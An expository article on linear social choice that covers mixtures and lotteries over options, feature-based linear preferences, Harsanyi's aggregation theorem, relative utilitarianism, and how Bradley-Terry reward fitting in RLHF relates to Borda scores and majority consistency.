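# Linear social choice: group decisions over mixtures of options

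## Mixtures, features and linear preferences

Linear social choice is the study of how a group should decide when it can mix its options in any proportions, or describe them by numerical features, and each member's utility is linear in those proportions or features. It is part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues coined the term "linear social choice" in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for a problem in training language models. Many people compare a model's answers and disagree, and the developer has to turn their comparisons into a single scoring function. The underlying questions are older. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem on how a group should rank lotteries when its members rank them by expected utility, and since the 1960s voting theorists have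 worked on rules that return a lottery instead of a single winner.

There are five main proposals for how to combine such preferences. The group can add up its members' utilities, fit one reward function to everybody's comparisons, require the result to respect unanimous and majority verdicts, choose a lottery that no other lottery beats, or let each part of the membership shape its own share of a mixture. Their defenders disagree about whether the group's ranking of mixtures must itself be linear, and about how much comparisons reveal about anyone's utilities. For AI, it is also unclear whether theorems about linear models hold for trained models.

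### Options, mixtures and lotteries

An *option* is a single alternative, such as a budget proposal, a person standing for office or a language model's response. Many papers call any option a "candidate". A *voter* is anyone or anything whose preferences go into the decision, such as a citizen, a paid annotator or a written principle. A *profile* is the collection of all the voters' rankings, or of their utilities if the decision rule takes those as input.

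A *mixture* gives each option a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. If the weights are probabilities, the mixture is a *lottery*. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) defines a voting rule that uses chance as a function from profiles to lotteries.

The weights can also be shares of time or money. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, imagine 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between education, transport, health and the military. One party proposes 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and another proposes 30, 10, 40 and 20. A fifty-fifty mixture of the two is a third budget, with 35, 20, 30 and 15 percent, and involves no randomness.

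A voter has *linear utility* over mixtures of three options A, B and C if the utility of a mixture p is

U(p) = p(A)·u(A) + p(B)·u(B) + p(C)·u(C),

where u(A), u(B) and u(C) are the voter's utilities for the options taken alone. For a lottery this is expected utility. For a budget the same formula is a stronger claim about the world. Brandl and Brandt point out that even their own, weaker assumptions leave no room for diminishing returns to spending, or for departments whose work complements each other.

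A voter's ranking of the options does not determine their ranking of the lotteries over those options. In an example from *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025), one set of utility values gives two lotteries expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and another set gives them 0.6 and 0.8, reversing their order. Some theorists therefore avoid utilities and compare lotteries by stochastic dominance, which needs only the ranking of the options. One lottery dominates another if, for every option, it has at least as high a probability of producing that option or one ranked above it. Many pairs of lotteries cannot be ranked this way.

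### A group of two camps

An example with three options, A, B and C, will recur below. Sixty percent of the voters have utilities 1, b and 0 for them, in that order, and the other forty percent have utilities 0, b and 1.

| | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | b | b |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Even lottery between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether b is 0.7 or 0.45, the larger group ranks A over B over C and the smaller group ranks C over B over A, so ballots that record only rankings are the same in both cases. But with b = 0.7, B is a compromise that every voter prefers to the even lottery between A and C, while with b = 0.45 every voter prefers the lottery.

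### The triangle of lotteries

Economists draw preferences of this kind in a triangle, based on a 1950 diagram by Jacob Marschak that HET Website's *The Early Debates* explains. The horizontal axis shows the probability of A, the vertical axis shows the probability of C, and B gets the remaining probability. The corner at the origin is B for certain, the right-hand corner is A, and the top corner is C. Every lottery over the three is a point inside the triangle or on its edge, and a mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

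For the larger group, replacing p(B) by 1 − p(A) − p(C) in the utility formula gives

U(p) = b + (1 − b)·p(A) − b·p(C).

These voters are indifferent between lotteries with the same value of this sum, which lie on a straight line with slope (1 − b)/b. The slope doesn't depend on the probabilities, so all the group's indifference lines are parallel. EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis* gives the slope for any three outcomes x1, x2 and x3 as [u(x2) − u(x1)] / [u(x3) − u(x2)], with the probability of x1 on the horizontal axis and that of x3 on the vertical. For the smaller group, the slope is b/(1 − b).

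In the picture, each group's indifference line passes through the corner B. The larger group gains by moving below its line, towards A, and the smaller group gains by moving above its own, towards C. With b = 0.45, the larger group's line has a slope of about 1.22 and the smaller group's about 0.82, and every lottery in the wedge between them is better than B for everybody. With b = 0.7, the slopes are about 0.43 and 2.33. The larger group's line is now below the smaller group's, so no lottery is better than B for both groups.

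Straight, parallel indifference lines represent the *independence axiom* geometrically. A voter who satisfies it and prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. Real people violate this axiom in the Allais paradox. Offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most subjects take the certain million. Offered a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the 10% chance. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. In the triangle the four lotteries form a parallelogram, as EconPort shows, so parallel indifference lines must rank both pairs the same way. Linear utility is therefore an idealisation for individuals too. Brandl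 and Brandt cite violations like these and work with a wider class of preferences that includes linear utility as a special case.

### Options as points, voters as directions

The 2024 model starts from features instead of probabilities. Ge and colleagues describe each of m options by a *feature vector*, a list of d numbers, which makes an option a point in d-dimensional space. Each voter has a *parameter vector* θ, also d numbers long, which holds the weight the voter puts on each feature. The reward of an option c with feature vector x is the inner product of the two lists:

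r(c) = ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Suppose the features of a written answer are its accuracy and its brevity, and that one answer scores (3, 1) and another (1, 2). A voter with weights (1, 1) gives them rewards of 4 and 3 and prefers the first. A voter with weights (1, 3) gives them 6 and 7 and prefers the second. For any voter, only the difference between the two feature vectors matters, here (2, −1), so a voter with weights (θ₁, θ₂) prefers the first answer exactly when 2θ₁ − θ₂ is positive. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a comparison as a direction in feature space and the voter's response as a single bit, the sign of that direction's inner product with the voter's weights. It also scales every weight vector to length 1, since multiplying a voter's weights by a positive number changes none of the voter's rankings.

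The parameter vectors that give two options equal reward form a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to the difference between the two feature vectors. This boundary splits the space of parameter vectors into two half-spaces, one for each strict preference between the two options. The boundaries for all pairs of options together cut the space into cone-shaped regions, and voters inside the same region rank all the options the same way. A ranking is *feasible* if it corresponds to one of these regions, that is, if some linear utility produces it without ties.

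Often only a few rankings are feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal case with three options that have one feature each, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ, so the order is right, middle, left if θ is positive and left, middle, right if θ is negative. The other four possible rankings put the middle option first or last. No linear reward can do that, because the middle option's feature value is the average of the other two, so its reward must be the average of their rewards.

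With d features and more than d + 1 options, at least one ranking is always infeasible, and the share of rankings that are feasible soon becomes very small as options are added. In two dimensions, m options form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair contributes one line through the origin, and these lines divide the plane into at most m(m − 1) sectors. Four options therefore have at most 12 feasible rankings out of 24, and ten options have at most 90 out of 3,628,800.

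The model differs from ordinary voting theory mainly in restricting which rankings are allowed. A ranking is feasible if some parameter vector θ produces it. Ge and colleagues (2024) assume that every voter's ranking is feasible and require the group's ranking to be feasible too. A standard voting rule can return any order of the options, so it may return an infeasible one. Feasibility is easy to check with a linear program that searches for a θ giving each option at least one unit more reward than the next. The order is feasible exactly when such a θ exists.

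How restrictive linearity is depends on the features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that utility has to be linear in the chosen features but may be nonlinear in the raw attributes behind them. For example, if a reader prefers medium-length answers, their utility is not linear in length, but it can be linear in length and length squared. For text, the features are usually an *embedding*, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. Ge and colleagues (2026) assume that embeddings are rich enough for people's preferences to be linear in them. They base this important assumption on an unproven claim about language models, the "linear representation hypothesis."

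In other applications, people choose the features by hand, and there are few voters and features. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses five datasets with 17 to 404 voters and 4 to 24 features. In the dataset with 404 voters, people chose which of two hypothetical patients, each described by eight clinical and behavioural attributes, should receive a kidney.

### Where the two settings meet

In the 2024 paper, the options are fixed points, and the rule takes in rankings of those points and returns a ranking of them. Mixtures enter only when the group may also choose a lottery over the options, as in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025), which studies how much welfare a group can lose when its voting rule is given rankings but not utilities.

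One line of algebra joins the settings. Let a lottery choose option c with probability p(c), and let x(c) be that option's feature vector. For a voter, or a learned reward, with parameter vector θ, the expected reward is

Σ p(c)·⟨θ, x(c)⟩ = ⟨θ, Σ p(c)·x(c)⟩.

The left side is the average of the rewards, and the right side is the reward of the average feature vector. They are equal because a weighted sum can move inside an inner product. Any linear voter therefore values a lottery over points in feature space the same as a single point at the probability-weighted average of their positions. On the line with options at 0, 1 and 2, an even lottery between the two ends has an average position of 1, so every linear voter is indifferent between that lottery and the middle option. The average may not match an actual option. For example, the midpoint between the embeddings of two answers is usually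 not the embedding of any answer.

The two-camp example also fits the feature model, with feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for A, B and C, and parameter vectors (1, b, 0) and (0, b, 1) for the voters. A lottery's average feature vector is then its list of probabilities, so the set of average feature vectors is the triangle of lotteries. All six rankings are feasible. Ordinary lotteries are thus the special case of the feature model in which each option has its own feature.

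The weighted average of the voters' utilities for an option equals the option's utility under the weighted average of their parameter vectors, with the same weights. The group's combined utility is therefore also linear.

A group that judges lotteries by a linear criterion never does better by randomising than by choosing the best single option. The expected reward of a lottery is an average of the rewards of its options, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If several options tie for best, any mixture of them is equally good.

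One such criterion is the expected utility of whichever of the two camps does worse. With b = 0.45, A and C score 0, B scores 0.45, and the even lottery between A and C scores 0.5, more than any option alone. With b = 0.7, B scores 0.7 and no lottery does better. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik randomise for a different reason. They judge a voting rule by its worst case over all utilities consistent with the rankings, and this worst case is also not linear in a lottery's weights.

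### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known use of the feature model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for adjusting a language model after its main training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has compared. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, so for a single prompt it is a lottery over responses.

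To fit the reward, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

When two options have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability one half. The option with the higher reward is preferred with probability about 73% when the gap is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. Training fits the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable, by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))) over those comparisons. The linear model corresponds to building r by removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, keeping the embedding underneath fixed, and learning only a parameter vector on top. Halpern and colleagues call this an analytically convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding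 too.

The formula treats disagreement as noise. This is statistically reasonable if annotators are all judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. If they hold different values, the fitted reward is a compromise between them, and the loss function determines which compromise it is.

In the last stage the developer chooses the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and it is not linear in the policy's probabilities. Without the penalty, the argument about linear criteria would apply and the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β·r) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the response's reward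 and the constant β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. The variety in the responses therefore comes from the penalty rather than from disagreement among the voters.

### Unanimity and majority

Social choice theorists use conditions called axioms to test any rule that combines rankings. Ge and colleagues state two of these axioms for the linear model.

*Pareto optimality* (PO) requires that if every voter prefers option a to option b, the group ranks a above b. Every standard voting rule satisfies PO in the ordinary setting, but a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate it.

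*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the group to adopt the ranking formed by the majority verdicts on every pair of options, provided that the verdicts do form a ranking and that it is feasible. They may not form one, since majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Even when the verdicts do form a ranking, the features may rule it out. Ge and colleagues construct a profile in which every voter's ranking is feasible but the majority ranking is not.

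In the group with two camps, the larger camp wins every pairwise vote, so PMC selects A over B over C whether b is 0.7 or 0.45. PO does not apply to any pair of the three options, because the camps disagree about every pair.

That changes when PO also covers lotteries. Every voter prefers B to the even lottery between A and C when b = 0.7, and every voter prefers the lottery when b = 0.45, so the group must rank them the same way in each case. PO is far more demanding over all mixtures than over a short list of options. If the group's ranking of lotteries is linear, only weighted sums of the voters' utilities can satisfy PO.

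## The view that the group should add up individual utilities

The main argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that a group and its members all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group never goes against a unanimous preference. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

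### Harsanyi's theorem

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the theorem for a finite set of options and all the lotteries over them. Its premises are:

- *Expected utility.* Each voter's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, and so does the group's ranking.
- *Strong Pareto.* If every voter likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, so does the group. If at least one of those voters strictly prefers p, the group strictly prefers p.

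It follows that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

U₀(p) = w₁U₁(p) + w₂U₂(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p) + c,

where U₀ is the group's utility and the others are the voters'. The weights are unique if, for each voter, there are two lotteries that this voter ranks differently while everybody else is indifferent between them. Harsanyi's original proof tacitly relied on this condition. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, gave a proof that does without it. Border also assumed less about unanimity, requiring only that the group be indifferent when all its members are. That is enough for a weighted sum, but some of the weights may be negative.

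The theorem still holds approximately when its Pareto premise fails by a small amount. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows the group's utility for x to be up to ε lower than its utility for y even when every member likes x at least as much as y. Some weighted sum of the members' utilities is then within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery.

The premise that the group itself must maximise expected utility is more controversial. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it leaves no room for giving people fair chances.

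### A proof by geometry

Each voter's utilities for the m options form a vector. Subtracting the vector's average from every entry gives a vector uᵢ whose entries sum to zero. This changes no preference between lotteries, because the probabilities in every lottery sum to 1. The same subtraction turns the group's utilities into a vector w. Moving from lottery q to lottery p changes the probabilities by v = p − q, whose entries also sum to zero. Voter i prefers p to q exactly when ⟨uᵢ, v⟩ is positive, and the group does exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ is positive.

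The *cone of the voters* contains every sum λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ in which no λ is negative. Suppose w lies outside this cone. Let c be the point of the cone closest to w, and let v = c − w. Because c is the closest point, v is perpendicular to c and makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every vector in the cone. So ⟨uᵢ, v⟩ ≥ 0 for every voter. But w = c − v, so

⟨w, v⟩ = ⟨c, v⟩ − ⟨v, v⟩ = −|v|² < 0.

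Adding a small multiple of v to the lottery that gives every option the same probability produces a new lottery that every voter likes at least as much as the old one but the group likes less. This contradicts the Pareto premise, so w lies in the cone, and its λ's are the weights.

By Farkas's lemma, either w is in the cone or some direction v has ⟨uᵢ, v⟩ ≥ 0 for every i and ⟨w, v⟩ < 0, but not both. This argument produces nonnegative weights. *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming* (Mandler, 2005) shows how stronger Pareto conditions make all of them positive.

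PO covers only strict preferences, so the argument needs one more step. If every voter strictly favours some move, adding a little of it to v makes every voter strictly gain while the group still loses, so PO fails. If there is no such move, PO does not constrain the group's preferences. This happens in the group of two camps when b = 0.5, because the camps' preferences over lotteries are then exact opposites.

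### Lotteries over feature vectors

The proof carries over to the feature model, with parameter vectors θᵢ in place of the uᵢ and differences between lotteries' average feature vectors in place of v. The proof requires that these differences can point in any direction. They can if the differences between the options' feature vectors span the whole d-dimensional space, which requires at least d + 1 options. The lotteries' average feature vectors then fill a solid region, and a small enough step in any direction from a point inside it stays in the region.

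PO over lotteries confines the group's parameter vector to the cone of the voters' parameter vectors because it tests every direction, whereas PO over a finite list of options tests only one direction for each pair.

The voters in the earlier example about accuracy and brevity have weights (1, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose we add a third answer with features (1, 1), and the group's parameter vector is (4, 1).

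| | Voter 1: (1, 1) | Voter 2: (1, 3) | Group: (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (3, 1) | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Second answer (1, 2) | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Third answer (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lottery: 25% first, 75% third | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

The voters agree only that the third answer is the worst. The group also ranks it last, as would any group vector with two positive weights, so the group satisfies PO over the three answers. But both voters prefer the second answer to the lottery in the last row, while the group prefers the lottery. The cone of these two voters contains only vectors whose weight on brevity is between one and three times their weight on accuracy. The group's vector (4, 1) is outside it, and the only way to build it from the voters' vectors is 5.5·(1, 1) − 1.5·(1, 3), which gives the second voter a negative weight.

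*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted average of the voters' parameter vectors. It considers a model that chooses between pairs of responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and measures how much each voter gains compared with a model that chooses at random. The gain is linear in an "impact vector" rather than in the model's parameters. This vector is the average, over pairs, of the feature difference between the two responses multiplied by the model's probability of choosing the first response minus one half. To maximise the weighted sum of gains, the developer points the model's parameter vector in the direction of the voters' weighted average and keeps increasing its length, so that the model picks the response with the higher total utility almost every time.

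### Weights and scales

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. For the two voters above, equal weights give the vector (2, 4), under which the first and second answers tie at 10. Doubling the second voter's parameter vector to (2, 6) changes none of that voter's preferences, but the sum becomes (3, 7) and the second answer wins by 17 to 16. If both vectors are instead scaled to length 1, the convention in the 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues, the first answer wins. The length of a voter's vector therefore affects how much that voter counts in the sum.

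Adding up individual utilities requires comparing them between people. Choices between lotteries show whether one improvement matters twice as much to a person as another, but not whether it matters twice as much to that person as to somebody else.

Harsanyi's theorem also allows the weights to change when preferences change. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a planner could satisfy its premises while giving almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to people with unusual preferences. They regard the first as a form of paternalism and the second as a form of minority protection.

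This view still has consequences for the group of two camps. If the larger camp's utilities have a total weight of t and the smaller camp's have a weight of 1 − t, then A scores t, B scores b and C scores 1 − t. With b = 0.45, B cannot win for any t, because either t or 1 − t is at least 0.5. With b = 0.7, B wins if t is between 0.3 and 0.7, A wins if t is higher, and C wins if t is lower.

If every voter counts equally and the utilities in the example are comparable, t is 0.6. A then scores 0.6, B scores b and C scores 0.4, so B wins when b = 0.7 and A wins when b = 0.45. The choice switches at b = 0.6. If b is 0.55, the group therefore chooses A even though everybody prefers B to the even lottery between A and C. This choice doesn't violate PO, because the larger group prefers A to B.

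### Giving every voter the same range

The best-known way to fix the scale is *relative utilitarianism*. It sets the utility of each voter's worst option to 0 and that of their best option to 1, and then adds up the results:

ûᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ).

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions. The two camps' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism gives the results above.

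Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. Every lottery is as good for a voter as some gamble between that voter's best and worst options. If p is as good as a 70% chance of the best option and q is as good as a 40% chance, the voter's preference for p over q has strength 0.3. Their additional axiom requires the group to be indifferent between p and q when two voters disagree about them with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's premises and the condition that makes the weights unique, this axiom yields relative utilitarianism. They acknowledge that treating these strengths as comparable is a moral judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

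The judgement can change which policy is favoured. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives the example of a monopolist that charges students $20 and adults $35 if separate prices are allowed, and everyone $30 if they are not. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Separate prices give students a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250. The uniform price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, a larger total. But suppose each group's surplus is rescaled so that 0 means no surplus and 1 means the surplus it would get if the good were free. Both groups then score 0.25 under separate prices, while under the uniform price students score about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. With equally many students and adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices.

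The scale also depends on which options are used to find a voter's best and worst. Suppose we add an option D to the group of two camps with b = 0.7, and D gives the larger group 0 and the smaller group −1. Nobody prefers D to any other option, but it doubles the smaller group's range, so that group's normalised utilities for A, B and C become 0.5, 0.85 and 1. A now scores 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.8 and B scores 0.6·0.7 + 0.4·0.85 = 0.76, so the group switches from B to A.

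Peitler and Schlag therefore separate two rules. One normalises utilities over the menu, which is the set of options currently available, so adding or removing an option may change how the others rank. The other normalises over all the options that are possible in the setting, so preferences about unavailable options affect the choice. They characterise each rule by a different weakening of Arrow's conditions, for settings with n voters and at least 2n + 4 possible options.

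In an example from the economist David Pearce, a planner chooses between two options. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options used for normalising, each of the first four children has utility 1 for x and 0 for y, and x wins by four to one. If the planner also considers possible options in which one of those four children would die, losing a toy barely changes their normalised utilities, and y wins. The wider set is clearly better for choices like this one, but someone then has to decide which options are possible, and that decision affects the weights.

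### Arrow's theorem with lotteries

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule that turns every profile of rankings into a group ranking can satisfy both PO and *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) without making one voter a dictator. IIA requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two.

Lotteries do not remove the difficulty, because they reveal how strongly a voter prefers one option to another only by comparison with a third. If A and B are the only options, a voter who prefers A wants as high a probability of A as possible, however slight the preference. Each camp ranks A and B the same way whether b is 0.7 or 0.45, so a rule that satisfies IIA must also rank them the same way in both cases, which a rule that adds up utilities does not do.

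Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when voters have expected-utility preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, showed that when the group's preferences must also be represented by an expected-utility function, the impossibility holds if the rule has to be continuous but fails without that requirement. Börgers and Choo count both this paper and Hylland's 1980 comment on it as strengthening Sen's result.

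Dhillon and Mertens's remedy is to weaken IIA. They argue that if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences, IIA must be violated, because the evidence about how strongly someone prefers one option to another comes from other options. They keep part of the condition but drop the requirement that the group ignore changes in how strongly people prefer things.

Relative utilitarianism is also discontinuous. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one voter has utilities 1, 0.5 + ε and 0 for three options, and another has 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, the group has the same strict preference for the middle option over the other two. At ε = 0, it is indifferent among all three. Small errors in estimating utilities can therefore create or remove a group preference, but only when the totals are almost equal.

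### Weights from smaller groups

Another derivation uses the *extended Pareto* condition, which requires that if two groups with no members in common both prefer lottery p to lottery q, the merged group must prefer p too. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, combined this condition with equal treatment of voters and a weak form of IIA, and concluded that only relative utilitarianism satisfies all three. Börgers and Choo later found errors in the theorem and its proof. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, repaired the result for sets of voters who all agree that one particular lottery is better than another.

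That agreement gives us a common unit, because we can scale everybody's utilities so that the gap between the two agreed lotteries is 1. By Farkas's lemma, the merged group's utility vector is a weighted sum of the two smaller groups' vectors. Since all three vectors have the same gap, the weights sum to 1, and the merged vector lies on the line segment between the other two.

When three voters' vectors form a triangle, each pair's merged vector lies on one side of it. The vector for all three voters must lie on the line from each corner to the merged vector on the opposite side, so these three lines meet at one point. By Ceva's theorem, this requires the ratios on the three sides to be consistent. If the first voter counts twice as much as the second, and the second three times as much as the third, then the first must count six times as much as the third. Each voter therefore has a single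 weight that stays the same in every group. The argument fails if all the vectors lie on one line, and Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give a counterexample for that case.

A voter's weight may still depend on that voter's own preferences, but not on anybody else's. This rules out minority protection, because a planner who practises it must compare a person's preferences with other people's. Börgers and Choo reach the same conclusion more directly, with an axiom about the rate at which the planner trades one person's chances of their best option against another's. To rule out paternalism, they also require that this rate not change when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Equal treatment then gives relative utilitarianism. Their proof works for at least three voters and more than six times as many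 options as voters.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also derives unique weights from preferences alone, but for a different welfare function from the one relative utilitarianism uses. Each derivation relies on a principle about how people's preferences should count, and Harsanyi's premises include no such principle.

### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Harsanyi believed that his theorem provided a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen in the 1970s, and John Weymark in 1991, objected that the theorem adds up *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities* rather than well-being. These utilities are numbers whose expected value represents a person's ranking of lotteries. Any increasing function of that expected value represents the same ranking, and expected utility theory does not establish that the version Harsanyi used is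 the one that measures how well a person's life goes.

The online essay *Harsanyi's trick* uses the remoteness of a trip to illustrate the problem. One could measure remoteness in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, but an overall ranking of trips cannot be linear in both.

The distinction between utility and well-being can change the decision in the group of two camps. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. With b = 0.7, B gives everybody a well-being of 0.49, while A gives 60% of people a well-being of 1 and the rest 0, an average of 0.6. Someone who adds up well-being therefore chooses A, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher for B, because taking square roots gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call the view that such gains matter more prioritarianism, and treat it as a rival to utilitarianism.

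In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point. She tentatively holds that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but ordinary usage did not determine exactly how many times larger one improvement was than another. Harsanyi then proposed a precise meaning for the word and asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense, so he had no other exact quantity to confuse with utility. Sen, by contrast, was willing to rely on introspection for numbers that choices do not reveal.

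Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that even if utility measures well-being for each person, the theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being, because it contains no standard for comparing one person's well-being with another's. Weymark (2005) defends the original objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He grants the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he does not accept that their proposal vindicates Harsanyi.

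Whichever side is right about the word, the theorem creates a difficulty for a utilitarian who measures well-being by something other than von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. In the square-root example, the even lottery between A and C has an expected average well-being of 0.5, compared with 0.49 for B. A planner who maximises expected well-being therefore prefers the lottery, although every member prefers B. To avoid overruling them, the planner would have to adopt a weighted sum of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities or stop ranking lotteries by expected value.

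## The view that one reward should be fitted to everyone's comparisons

Developers of language models cannot add up utilities directly, because they observe only comparisons, often just a few from each annotator. Standard practice is to fit one Bradley-Terry reward to all the comparisons and treat it as the group's utility.

There is a strong practical case for fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons. For a linear reward, the loss is a convex function of the parameter vector, so every local minimum is global and a standard optimiser will find it. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so developers can process millions of them in small batches. Annotators don't have to rank all the options, and developers don't have to record who made each comparison. The fitted reward can also score responses that no annotator has seen, which a voting rule over a fixed list cannot do. Halpern and colleagues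 add that such methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree.

When annotators disagree, the theoretical case for fitting one reward to all their comparisons depends on how flexible the reward is. If the reward can assign any score to each option, the fit reproduces the Borda count, a well-regarded voting rule from the 18th century.

### The connection to Borda scores

The *Borda score* of an option is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a random option. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed ranking options this way. When each option's score can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda scores.

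Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the developer draws the two options in each comparison independently from a distribution D. Let P(a, z) be the share of voters who prefer a to z, with P(a, a) = ½. The Borda score of a is then

Borda(a) = Σ D(z)·P(a, z),

where the sum runs over all options z. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is

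L(r) = −Σ D(a)·D(z)·P(a, z)·log σ(r(a) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero, which gives

Σ D(z)·σ(r(a) − r(z)) = Borda(a).

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for a. It increases with r(a) and is the same function of r(a) for every option. So one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

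The proof assumes the loss has a finite minimum. If one option beats all the others unanimously, for example, there is no such minimum, because raising that option's reward always lowers the loss. Developers usually add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a minimum. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalised fit still ranks options by their average win rates.

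PO follows directly. If every voter prefers a to b, then every voter who prefers b to some third option z also prefers a to z. So a does at least as well as b against every z. Since a also beats b directly, it has the higher Borda score.

In the group of two camps, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60 to 40. If the developer samples the three options equally often, their Borda scores are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43, so the fitted reward ranks A first, B second and C third. The fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Under these rewards, A beats B with probability 57% and beats C with probability 63%, although the true share is 60% in both cases. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can match all three shares, because equal shares require equal reward gaps, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two.

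These rewards are the same whether b is 0.7 or 0.45, if voters always pick the option they prefer. With b = 0.7, the fit therefore ranks A first even though B has the larger sum of utilities. The effect on the final model depends on the constant β, which sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. The gap of 0.27 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.3 when β is 1, and by 15 when β is 10.

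Even with free scores, the fit fails PMC. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the fit puts red first. But blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and the majority ranking is blue, red, green.

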